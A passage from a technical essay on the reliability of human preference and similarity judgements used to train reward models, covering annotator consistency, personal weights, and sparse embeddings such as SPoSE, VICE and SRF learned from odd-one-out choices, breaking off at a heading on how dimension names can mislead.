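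Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. If answers varied only at random, models from sessions a week apart should agree as well as models from consecutive sessions. Instead, agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which suggests that some people's preferences really changed, rather than just noise in their answers.

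Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others' choices fluctuated without a clear pattern. Someone who uses fewer features may have decided what matters or may just be bored. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. They add that methods based only on choices are poorly suited to telling the two apart. Models had error rates 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and decision rules were unstable, and the errors for those people grew over time.

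The study may understate how unstable people's judgements are. It started with 1,227 participants who passed every attention check, but two-thirds of them did not complete three valid sessions. Those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

Similarity judgements of AI responses have been tested less. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Ratings from different annotators differed more, especially for overall similarity and similarity of meaning. This suggests that annotators' disagreements are lasting, although a one-point change is a quarter of the scale and could still alter which of two pairs looks more alike.

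Researchers can also check consistency without repeating any question. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for preference cycles among the pairs that an annotator has already judged. This saves money, but it is a weak test of carelessness, because someone who compares three items in pairs by flipping a coin produces a cycle only a quarter of the time. A careful annotator can also produce one by switching criteria, for example by judging two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third on fluency.

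*Compare without Despair* (2024) has a rater compare several pairs of responses that the same two language models wrote for one prompt, and counts the rater as consistent if they keep favouring the same model. But each pair contains new text, so a rater may favour the other model because the weaker one happened to write a better response. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding whether a prompt distinguishes two models than for judging the rater.

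### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

People who collect preference data often assume that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. One good reason is that annotators use rating scales differently. One person may rate a response 4 while another who likes it just as much rates it 3. Asking which of two responses is better avoids this problem.

In the data from Zhang and colleagues, however, agreement was higher in HelpSteer2, which used ratings, than in MultiPref, which used comparisons. The two datasets had different prompts, responses and annotators, so the format may not have caused the difference. The researchers also subtracted each person's rating of one response from their rating of the other, which cancels out any habit of rating high or low.

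Different people's ratings can be extremely consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.967. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the responses vary widely in quality, because everyone can tell the best from the worst. The same people would probably agree less about 300 responses of similar quality, such as repeated samples from one good language model.

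The stability of judgements seems to depend more on how close the options are than on the format. Boerstler and colleagues used the same format and the same people, and stability still ranged from over 99% on easy questions to 86% on hard ones. A developer could raise agreement by asking only easy questions, but the answers would do little to improve the reward model.

The evidence on similarity questions is also inconclusive. To compare questions with different numbers of options, we can measure how far the average majority share lies between guessing and unanimity. It is 51% of the way for Zheng and colleagues' odd-one-out questions and 30% for the persuasiveness comparisons in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. But photographs of an abacus, a beetle and a bison differ far more obviously than two arguments for the same position, so the gap may reflect the items rather than the type of question. With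 AI responses, agreement depends on which kind of similarity people are judging. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* agreed most about form.

A proper test would have the same people judge the same responses in each format, then repeat the judgements some days later. None of these studies did this, so there is little basis for claiming that odd-one-out questions about chatbot responses would give less noisy data than preferences or ratings.

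Padmakumar and colleagues report that asking annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response gave more reliable results than asking for their own preference. But this method measures annotators' beliefs about what other people prefer, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers can try to make people's answers fit the choice model instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a simple delivery game in which a vehicle gains or loses points as it moves around a map. People saw two short paths and said which they preferred.

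People can sensibly compare two paths in at least two ways. They can add up the points in each path, as Christiano and colleagues' method assumes they do, or they can judge how far the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, which the researchers call regret. Suppose one path collects a coin but leads away from the goal, while the other collects nothing but heads straight for it. The first path has the higher total, but the second has less regret. If people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by totals, it may learn the wrong reward.

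The researchers taught participants the points for each event, so they knew the true reward and could check what an algorithm learned from the answers. They then tried three ways of influencing people:

- In the first experiment, they displayed either the total or the regret next to each path, without telling people to use it. Choices moved towards whichever number people saw, and the algorithm more often learned a reward that led to nearly optimal play.
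- In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. Choices again moved towards the model in both groups, which had ten people each. But the learned reward clearly improved only for regret, and training people to use totals led to comparatively poor results.
- In the third, they changed only the wording of the question. This had a significant effect for some preference models and settings but not others.

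Only the second and third methods are practical, because developers who already knew the true reward would not need to ask anyone. The researchers therefore also tested whether training carries over to a new game with different rules. Training in totals carried over, but training in regret had no significant effect. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired them.

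Training annotators may change what their answers measure. If a developer told every annotator to choose the shorter response, agreement would be almost perfect, but the answers would show only that they had followed the instruction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to change how people express a preference, not the underlying reward function. This is reasonable for their game, where the points are fixed and known to everyone. With chatbots, there is no known reward to check against, and a person who learns a way of judging may come to value different things.

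The same paper cites earlier studies that make the objection harder to dismiss. Annotators in those studies sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system, and they interpreted instructions such as preferring the more harmless response in different ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that preference data are more like survey responses than observations of stable preferences. On that view, an untrained annotator's answer also depends on the question and the screen, so it isn't a pure measurement either.

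Developers already instruct annotators in detail. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert cites the pages of guidance that OpenAI wrote for the people who ranked responses for InstructGPT. He also describes a typical data contract, worth about $500,000, in which the developer discards much of the first batches while the goals and methods become clearer. As a safeguard, developers could have some untrained users answer the same questions. If trained annotators agree with each other more but with users less, the training has made the data more consistent but less representative of users.

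People could be trained to judge each of the three responses on its own merits, which might reduce the context effects described earlier. The experiments above used only pairs of paths, so it is unknown whether this would work with three options.

### What pooling hides, and how personal weights could recover it

Pooled preferences can look very reliable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly splits its human judgements into random halves and estimates the preferences in each. The two sets of estimates match closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements carry a label and 0.966 when they don't. The paper warns that these figures are not a human performance ceiling. A population that is firmly split 60 to 40 will give roughly the same split in each half, however strongly the majority and minority disagree.

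Reward models trained on merged labels largely fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed which was better and 1.34 when they held strong, opposing preferences. Training on every individual judgement instead of the merged label didn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered a Bradley–Terry model's average confidence from 79% to 67% when annotators agreed, but the model still couldn't reliably distinguish those pairs from divided ones.

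One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to do this. Given one pair of responses that annotators disagreed about and one that they agreed about, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to tell which was which. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a group of reward models on the share of annotators who prefer each response. Both methods capture disagreement between people but don't, by themselves, explain what they disagree about.

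Readable dimensions could supply that explanation. Suppose everyone uses the same dimensions but each person weights them differently, as in the models that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to kidney decisions. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the loadings of responses A and B on dimension $k$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives it, then

$$P_i(B \succ A) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{ik}\,(b_k - a_k)\Big)$$

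In the Canberra example from the first section, replies A and B are equally accurate, but B has a long list of sights, so its loading for lists is 1 and A's is 0. If half of people give lists a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2, the first group chooses B 88% of the time, the second group 12%, and the two groups together 50%. A model with one set of weights would give lists a weight of zero, as if nobody cared about them, although the personal weights show that almost everyone does. For this to work, some of the weights have to be negative, even though the loadings can't be.

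The four causes of a split vote also look different in this model. A careless person's weights all shrink towards zero, while a person with unusual tastes has weights in different proportions from everyone else's. If someone changes their mind, their weights differ between two sessions. If two responses are equivalent, their loadings are the same, and the model predicts an even split whatever the weights.

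Boerstler and colleagues found that, on average, linear models fitted to different people made the same prediction for 78% of all possible pairs of patients, while models fitted to the same person in different sessions agreed on 83%. Some of the remaining disagreement is error from fitting a model to a few dozen answers. When the researchers generated answers by applying a fixed rule consistently, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

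The gap between 78% and 83% is modest, but it probably understates how much people differ. The models for different people were fitted to answers from all of their sessions, so they had less fitting error than the models for single sessions. People may differ more, or less, about chatbot responses than about kidney patients.

Estimating personal weights takes many answers from each person. Boerstler and colleagues used at least 300 from each participant to estimate weights for five features. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provided about nine usable judgements each, and the paper fits a single set of weights for everyone. Its model uses about 12 readable features, such as whether a response makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and correctly predicts 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose answers it wasn't trained on. An embedding with dozens of dimensions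 would need either far more data per person or a method that keeps each person's weights near the average unless their answers strongly support different ones.

An annotator's mistakes can also look like preferences. An annotator who misses a factual error will seem to give accuracy a low weight, even if they care about it as much as anyone. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, since they would probably miss the error again, but pointing out the error before asking again might reveal it.

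Shared dimensions have the practical advantage of providing a common scale for comparing people who never saw the same text. Personal weights therefore only require the dataset to record which annotator gave each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by contrast, needs at least two judgements of each response, which rules out many public datasets because each annotator rated different responses.

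## Learning sparse, non-negative dimensions from odd-one-out judgements

The examples so far assume that someone already knows which dimensions matter and how each reply loads on them. Cognitive scientists have developed methods that learn both the dimensions and the loadings from odd-one-out answers alone. These methods model similarity rather than preference, and researchers have tested them mostly on photographs of objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbot replies.

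### Embeddings from anchor questions

Ordinal embedding uses only comparisons to place items in a space so that items people find similar are close together. *Generalized Non-metric Multidimensional Scaling* (Agarwal, Wills and colleagues, 2007) uses statements that one pair of items is closer than another pair, and these statements can be incomplete and contradict each other. An anchor question produces a statement of this kind in which the two pairs share an item.

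Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, put anchor questions about neckties, floor tiles and letters of the alphabet to online workers. Let $\delta_{AB}$ be the squared distance between items A and B. Their model says that a person will find B more like A than C is with probability

$$\frac{\delta_{AC}}{\delta_{AB}+\delta_{AC}}$$

If B's squared distance from A is 1 and C's is 3, the probability is 75%. The full formula adds a small constant to each distance to keep the fit stable. In a typical run, each item first got 10 random questions. An algorithm then chose 25 more, each time picking the question whose answer would best narrow down the item's position.

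A classifier trained on the resulting positions could pick out striped ties and tell vowels from consonants. But someone had to think of stripes before looking for them, because nothing in the method lines up stripes with a single coordinate. Rotating all the positions together changes their coordinates but not the distances between them. The model's predictions depend only on those distances, so the judgements fit every rotation equally well. Most rotations blend stripes with colour, width and whatever else people noticed.

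Anchor questions may also lead people to consider fewer features. *VICE* speculates that people pick out the anchor's most prominent feature and compare the other two items on that feature alone. An odd-one-out question requires them to consider three pairs, and a single feature is rarely enough to compare all three.

### How SPoSE predicts an answer

Zheng and colleagues call their method Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE. It gives each item a list of non-negative loadings. To get the similarity of two items, it multiplies their loadings on each dimension and adds up the results, which is the dot product of the two lists:

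$$s(A,B) = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

The similarities of the three pairs then give the probability of each answer:

$$P(\text{C is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{s(A,B)}}{e^{s(A,B)}+e^{s(A,C)}+e^{s(B,C)}}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce formula for the best of three, with pairs as the options and similarities as the scores.

Take three new replies with the following loadings.

| Reply | Warmth | Detail | Brevity |
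|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

A and B share only warmth, so their similarity is 2 × 1.5, or 3. A and C share only brevity, which gives 0.5, and B and C share only detail, which gives 1. The exponentials of these similarities are 20.1, 1.6 and 2.7, so the odd one out is C with probability 0.82, A with probability 0.11 and B with probability 0.07. The calculation also shows that C is the most likely choice because A and B are both warm.

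Only qualities that both items have can make them similar. Two replies that both lack warmth are no more similar for it, though they would be in a model based on distances. Zheng and colleagues also tried distances and got slightly worse predictions.

The overall size of the loadings also affects the probabilities. Doubling every loading in the example quadruples the similarities to 12, 2 and 4, and the probability that C is the odd one out rises above 0.999. Large loadings therefore correspond to consistent answers. Doubling every coordinate in the basic formula for anchor questions above, however, does not change the result.

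Dot products make an item with a very large loading on one dimension similar to every other item that loads on that dimension. Suppose someone sees reply A, an exact copy of A, and a gushing reply with loadings (4, 0, 0). The two copies have a similarity of 5, but each has a similarity of 8 with the gushing reply. The formula gives a 2% chance that the person pairs the two copies, which is far too low for identical replies. This could matter for replies sampled from one language model, since many of them are near-copies.

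SPoSE also gives two items the same similarity whatever the third item is. In the earlier example, replacing the table with wine does not change the similarity of the tomato and the milk. The tomato becomes the odd one out because milk and wine are more similar. SPoSE therefore cannot represent a person who attends to different features when the third item changes.

### Finding the loadings

SPoSE starts with random loadings on more dimensions than it should need, then adjusts them to minimise

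$$-\sum_{\text{judgements}} \log P(\text{the person's answer}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{k} x_{ik}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the loading of item $i$ on dimension $k$. The first part measures how badly the model predicts the answers. In the example, a person who picks C adds 0.20 to it, and one who picks B adds 2.70. The second part is the L1 penalty, which adds up all the loadings and multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$.

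The L1 penalty makes the embedding sparse because it pushes every loading toward zero with the same force, however small the loading is. A loading stays above zero only if increasing it improves the fit to the judgements by at least as much as it adds to the penalty. A penalty on squared loadings would weaken near zero and leave many small values.

To choose $\lambda$, Zheng and colleagues held back 10% of the judgements and tried values from 0.0070 to 0.0100. A value of 0.0080 predicted the held-back judgements best. They therefore chose how sparse to make the embedding based on predictive accuracy, not on how easy it was to read.

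The L1 penalty also merges dimensions that are nearly the same. Suppose a reply loads 1 on "warm" and 1 on "friendly", and other replies also load about equally on both. One combined dimension with a loading of 1.41 gives the same similarities, since 1.41² is 2, and it lowers the reply's total loading from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on squared loadings would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour merging. Merging makes the list of dimensions shorter and easier to read, but it would be a drawback if warmth and flattery usually occurred together in the data, because a developer might want to reward one and discourage the other.

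Zheng and colleagues began with 90 dimensions. After training, many had an average loading below 0.02, compared with 0.64 for the densest one. They deleted these dimensions and kept 49. They chose the cut-off by judgement, and VICE later replaced it with a statistical test.

### When the constraints fix the axes

Rotation preserves dot products as well as distances, so SPoSE depends on its constraints to choose the axes. If we rotate the warmth and detail axes of the example by 45 degrees, the loadings become (1.41, 1.41, 1) for A, (0.71, 1.41, 0) for B and (−1.41, 1.41, 0.5) for C. The three similarities are still 3, 0.5 and 1, but C now has a negative loading, which SPoSE forbids. The L1 penalty would also be higher, because the sum of the loadings' absolute values rises from 7.5 to 9.3.

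Even a tiny rotation of these two axes breaks the non-negativity constraint. A has warmth but no detail, and C has detail but no warmth, so rotating the axes one way gives A a negative loading, and rotating them the other way gives C a negative loading.

This reasoning extends to any number of dimensions. Suppose we know the similarities exactly, and every dimension has at least one item that loads on it alone. If the rotation matrix had any negative entries, at least one of these items would get a negative loading. A rotation matrix with no negative entries can only reorder the dimensions, which is harmless.

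Real data may not contain pure items. In Zheng and colleagues' embedding, every object loaded on at least 3 of the 49 dimensions, and the median object loaded on 14, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The constraints still exclude most rotations.

Without pure items, several sets of axes can fit equally well. Suppose a large dataset contains three equally common types of reply, each with a different pair of the qualities warmth, detail and humour, and no other reply has any of these qualities. The table shows the true loadings and two alternatives that give exactly the same similarities.

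| Type of reply | True loadings (warmth, detail, humour) | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and funny | 0, 1, 1 | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.41, 0, 0 |
| Warm and funny | 1, 0, 1 | 0.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 0.71, 1.22, 0 |
| Warm and detailed | 1, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 1.33 | 0.71, 0.41, 1.15 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |

All three versions satisfy the non-negativity constraint because none of their loadings is negative. Alternative 2 even has a lower L1 penalty than the true version, although nobody would recognise warmth, detail or humour in it. Adding some replies that are only warm, some that are only detailed and some that are only funny would rule out both alternatives. A developer who wants readable dimensions should collect replies that show each quality separately.

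Odd-one-out judgements can't reveal a quality that every reply has to the same degree. If every reply loads 1 on politeness, all the similarities rise by 1 and every predicted probability stays the same, so the penalty removes the dimension. An embedding learned from uniformly polite replies would therefore lack the dimension needed to distinguish a rude reply from a polite one.

### What 1.45 million judgements produced

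Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE to 1,450,119 odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 kinds of object, each shown in a single photograph. People judged only about 0.14% of the more than a billion possible sets of three, and each pair of objects appeared together about 2.5 times on average. SPoSE still reached 63.7% accuracy, close to the noise ceiling.

A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories. The researchers retrained SPoSE without any judgement that included two or more of these objects, then used it to predict people's answers for all 17,296 possible sets of three. Its accuracy was 59.2%. The researchers also pooled people's answers to estimate how similar people find each pair of objects, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the model's predictions. SPoSE must have learned these similarities from how each object compared with objects outside the 48.

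The loadings affect predictions differently depending on which objects appear together. If two objects belong to the same category and the third doesn't, the answer depends mostly on how many dimensions the two share. If all three come from one category, they share most of their dimensions, so the answer depends on the sizes of the loadings. If the objects have almost nothing in common, the answer can depend on a single weak similarity, such as two photographs both being very red.

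Randomly chosen photographs rarely require people to make fine distinctions between objects in the same category, so Zheng and colleagues suggest collecting extra judgements within categories to capture them. If annotators always compared chatbot replies to the same prompt, the dataset would consist almost entirely of these harder cases, because three such replies are like three objects from one category.

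### VICE: how certain is each loading?

VICE keeps SPoSE's formula for predicting answers but learns the loadings differently. SPoSE's penalty amounts to assuming that loadings follow an exponential distribution, in which larger values become steadily rarer. The actual loadings looked different in SPoSE's two most important dimensions, where most objects had loadings close to zero and the rest covered a wide range.

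VICE therefore assumes a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero, which statisticians call a spike-and-slab prior:

$$p(x) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

The narrow spike covers items to which a dimension doesn't apply, and the wide slab covers items to which it does. For the photographs, the best settings gave the spike a weight of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.125, and the slab a standard deviation of 0.5. The method can treat whether a dimension applies to an item separately from how strongly it applies. The prior still penalizes very large loadings, because a bell curve falls off faster than an exponential one far from zero.

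VICE learns a mean and a standard deviation for each loading instead of a single number. During training, it draws a random value from each loading's normal distribution, sets negative values to zero and checks the prediction as SPoSE does. Loadings that the judgements determine precisely get small standard deviations.

VICE uses these standard deviations, instead of SPoSE's hand-picked cut-off, to decide which dimensions to delete. For each dimension, it counts the items whose loading is above zero with at least 95% probability, after correcting for the large number of tests. Before that correction, a loading of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would easily qualify, but the same loading with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have only an 84% chance of being above zero. VICE keeps a dimension if more than five items qualify. Training stops when the number of remaining dimensions hasn't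 changed for 500 passes through the data.

The rule gives a clear reason for keeping or deleting a dimension, but it could delete a rare but important one. If only four replies in a dataset contained dangerous advice, VICE would remove any dimension that captured it.

On the full set of photograph judgements, VICE and SPoSE were similarly accurate, at 63.8% and 63.7%. VICE needed fewer dimensions, with an average of 44 over 20 runs compared with 52 for SPoSE. For a set of 36 foods, VICE used 5 dimensions and SPoSE used 16, again with similar accuracy.

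VICE's main advantage is with small datasets. When trained on 5% of the judgements (roughly 65,000), SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. We would expect this because assumptions about the loadings matter most when there are few judgements to correct them.

*VICE* also reports results for 2,372 adjectives, based on about 800,000 judgements. These are its most relevant results for text. VICE predicted 55.9% of answers and SPoSE 56.2%, with a noise ceiling of 60.7%. The dimensions seemed to reflect qualities such as size and negative feeling. The method therefore isn't limited to pictures, though single words are far simpler than chatbot replies.

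### How many judgements are enough?

A theorem in the same paper gives a number of judgements that is enough for any embedding that uses SPoSE's formula. Suppose there are $m$ items and $d$ dimensions, and we round each loading to one of $k+1$ values. The theorem requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{m\,d\,\log(k+1) + \log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

judgements of randomly chosen sets of three. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the embedding's error rate on new judgements will then be less than $\varepsilon$ above its error rate in training.

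By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a fixed embedding's error rate on $n$ random judgements is below its true error rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. But training picks the best-looking embedding from $(k+1)^{md}$ candidates, any of which might look good by luck, so the proof multiplies this bound by the number of candidates. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

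For the photographs, $m$ is 1,854 and $d$ is 49, which makes 90,846 loadings. No loading exceeded 2.7, so rounding to the nearest half gives six steps and seven possible values. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.001,

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{90{,}846 \times \log 7 + \log 1000}{2 \times 0.1^2} \;\approx\; 8.8 \text{ million}$$

Reducing the failure probability to one in a million adds only about 345 judgements, but halving the tolerance quadruples the number required to about 35 million.

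Zheng and colleagues came close to the noise ceiling with a sixth of the 8.8 million judgements. For their roughly 1.3 million training judgements, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate on new judgements is within 26 percentage points of the training error. A model that was right on 64% of the training judgements could therefore be right on only 38% of new ones, hardly better than guessing.

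The theorem is so conservative because it covers every possible embedding, including absurd ones that training would never choose. It also counts two almost identical embeddings as separate risks, although they would make nearly all the same mistakes. Finally, it does not account for sparsity. If we count only embeddings in which each object has 14 non-zero loadings, the same argument requires about 4.9 million judgements.

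The remaining gap reflects how much one answer helps predict others. If similarities depend on only a few dozen dimensions, the similarities constrain each other, so people don't have to make every comparison. In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, Jamieson and Nowak likewise note that experiments suggest relatively few of the possible anchor questions are enough to determine an embedding.

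The theorem limits prediction errors, but the three sets of loadings for warm, detailed and funny replies all make the same predictions. Even with 8.8 million judgements, the theorem would not show whether the dimensions are the right ones.

### SRF: starting from a table of similarities

*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* describes a method called SRF that doesn't use individual judgements at all. It first turns them into a table of similarities between pairs. If people saw a pair $m$ times and chose it as the most similar pair $c$ times, its similarity is

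$$s = \frac{c+1}{m+2}$$

A pair that people saw 8 times and chose 5 times gets (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme values for rarely seen pairs by pulling them towards 0.5. This is a little high, since people who guessed would choose each pair only a third of the time. Pairs that nobody saw stay blank.

SRF then looks for a table of loadings $W$, with no negative entries, whose dot products match the known similarities as closely as possible:

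$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \sum_{\text{known pairs}} \big(s_{ij} - w_i \cdot w_j\big)^2$$

SRF ignores missing entries when it fits the loadings, then uses the loadings to predict those entries. It relies on non-negativity, rather than an L1 penalty, to produce zeros. This often works because there are no negative loadings to cancel out an unwanted similarity.

To choose the number of dimensions, SRF hides some known similarities, fits models with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and checks how well each model predicts the hidden ones. This test can miss surplus dimensions if the visible similarities already determine the hidden ones, because a model with too many dimensions could then predict them as well as the right model. For example, in a noise-free table with 35 dimensions, every similarity can be calculated from the objects' similarities to 35 suitable reference objects. For 1,854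 objects, those similarities make up less than 4% of the table. SRF reduces this problem by setting aside part of the table before the test begins.

The paper applies SRF to 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements, a larger version of Zheng and colleagues' dataset, and compares SRF with a SPoSE embedding from the same data.

| Method | Judgements | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE (2019) | 1.45 million | 49 | 63.7% |
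| VICE | 1.45 million | 44 on average | 63.8% |
| SPoSE, larger dataset | 4.7 million | 66 | 64.12% |
| SRF | 4.7 million | 35 | 63.97% |

SRF had almost the same accuracy as SPoSE with about half as many dimensions. The other 31 dimensions may still be meaningful, because a dimension that matters for only a few objects barely affects average accuracy. The shorter list may also have merged qualities that people would rather keep separate. We can't judge from accuracy which list better describes how people see objects.

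SRF also discards the third item in each judgement. This is reasonable if the third item is chosen at random, because its influence averages out. If annotators only compared replies to the same prompt, a pair's similarity would depend on which third reply appeared with it. For example, two moderately warm replies would seem more alike next to a cold reply than next to another warm one.

### From a fixed set of objects to new text

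SPoSE, VICE and SRF learn a separate list of loadings for each item and never process the item itself, so they have no loadings for a newly added 1,855th photograph until people have compared it with others. The harder test of SPoSE with 48 objects doesn't show that it can handle new objects, because each of those objects had appeared in many training judgements alongside other objects.

A reward model has to score replies that nobody has seen before, because a chatbot writes new ones throughout its training. Tamuz and colleagues estimated that adding an object to their system cost about $0.15 in human judgements. At that price, adding a million replies would cost $150,000, and training would have to stop while people judged them. Judging replies would also cost more than judging photographs. Workers in the photograph study earned half a cent per answer plus a bonus for each completed task,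 so the basic pay for 1.45 million answers was about $7,250. If annotators earn $15 an hour and take a minute to read three replies, the same number of answers would cost about $360,000.

The natural solution is to replace the lists with a function that calculates loadings from text. For example, a developer could add one layer to a language model:

$$x = \max(0,\; Vh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the language model's internal state, $V$ and $b$ are learned, and the maximum keeps the loadings non-negative. The developer could train this layer on odd-one-out answers with SPoSE's loss and penalty, or first learn loadings for a fixed set of replies and then train the layer to reproduce them. If the internal state has 4,096 numbers and there are 49 dimensions, $V$ has about 200,000 entries. That is about twice the number of loadings for the photographs, but the size of $V$ doesn't grow as new replies arrive.

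*Relative Comparison Kernel Learning with Auxiliary Kernels* (2013) combines the two approaches by supplementing anchor answers with other information about the objects. Its theoretical reason for adding this information is that limiting the number of dimensions lets a method infer answers to questions nobody asked, but in the worst case all of those answers could differ from the ones people would give.

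A function of the text can use only what the language model represents, so it may miss things that affect people's judgements and that a separate list for each item could capture. Zheng and colleagues found that existing word vectors, which come from patterns in text, predicted at most 49.3% of the odd-one-out answers about photographs. They were weaker than SPoSE on some visual properties, such as being pink or flat, perhaps because people seldom write about these properties. Nobody had trained these vectors on the judgements, so a trained layer should do better, especially for items that are themselves text. Developers would have to test this on replies absent from training, as well as on new questions about familiar replies.

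If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, and each reply has its own list of loadings, nothing connects the dimensions for one prompt with those for another. The first dimension could mean warmth for questions about travel and brevity for questions about tax, and every prediction would stay the same. SRF wouldn't solve this, because it assumes that entries are missing at random, whereas here every similarity between replies to different prompts would be missing.

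Comparing replies to different prompts would link the dimensions across prompts, but people would then mostly judge by topic. Given a recipe, a poem and some tax advice, few would pair two because both were concise. A shared layer makes it possible to compare replies within each prompt, since the same $V$ produces the loadings for every reply and two dimensions can't easily swap places for one prompt alone.

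## Reading the learned dimensions and testing their names

The examples in the previous section gave every dimension a name, such as warmth or brevity. But SPoSE, VICE and SRF produce only columns of loadings, and someone has to look at the items to work out what each column means. People who inspect a reward model will probably read the names more often than the numbers, so a wrong name could hide a fault in the model.

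### From loadings to names

To name a dimension, researchers usually sort the items by their loadings on it, show some of them to people and ask what the high-loading ones have in common. The best-known names are those of the 49 dimensions in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which come from odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on that study, reports that people labelled most of the 49 easily and consistently, with names such as "food-related" and "red".

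Other studies differ in how much of the ranking they showed labellers. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, treated VGG-16, an image-classifying neural network, as a participant. They learned 70 dimensions from its odd-one-out choices and asked people to name them. Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025), in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, learned 36 dimensions from 1.87 million anchor questions about photographs of materials such as wool and granite. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* names dimensions that come from brain scans.

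| Study | What labellers saw for each dimension |
|---|---|
| *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* | 38 people saw the 20 highest-scoring images |
| Mahner and colleagues | 12 people saw 30 images in five rows, from the highest loadings down to the 32nd percentile |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 20 people saw images from high to low loadings |
| *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* | People saw up to 21 videos at seven levels, from very typical to not typical at all |

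Labellers who see only the replies with the highest loadings on a dimension can't tell how those replies differ from the rest. If the top 20 are all polite, labellers may well name the dimension "polite", even if the replies at the bottom are just as polite. Showing them replies from the whole range makes this mistake easier to spot.

Researchers can also name dimensions without labellers. Zheng and colleagues used an existing list of 5,929 properties that people had named for 638 objects. For each SPoSE dimension, they looked for the weighted combination of properties that best predicted the loadings. "Is red" dominated one dimension, and "made of metal" was among the main properties for another. Some results are harder to interpret, such as a dimension whose most influential properties included being for birthdays, being used in church, doing stunts and being made of wood.

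### Do labellers agree?

In the study of materials, Schmidt and colleagues collected an average of 40 labels per dimension. The three most frequent labels made up 81% of the answers on average, though the lowest figure for any dimension was 15%.

This measure doesn't show whether the frequent labels mean the same thing. Suppose people give 40 labels for each of two dimensions of chatbot replies. For one dimension, 32 of the labels are "warm", "friendly" or "kind". For the other, 32 are "warm", "long" or "apologetic". Both dimensions score 80%, but only the first seems to have a single meaning.

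Mahner and colleagues asked two experts to judge whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret. The experts agreed 90% of the time. They worked in the researchers' laboratory but didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from neural networks. Overall, they found the networks' dimensions less interpretable than the human ones.

People are good at finding themes, so they may agree on a name for a meaningless dimension. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* warns that a model with too many dimensions can use the extra ones to fit noise, and that the extra dimensions may still look coherent. One could check for this by rotating the embedding at random, mixing some of the resulting meaningless dimensions with the real ones, and seeing whether labellers agree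 less on names for the meaningless ones.

### How a name can mislead

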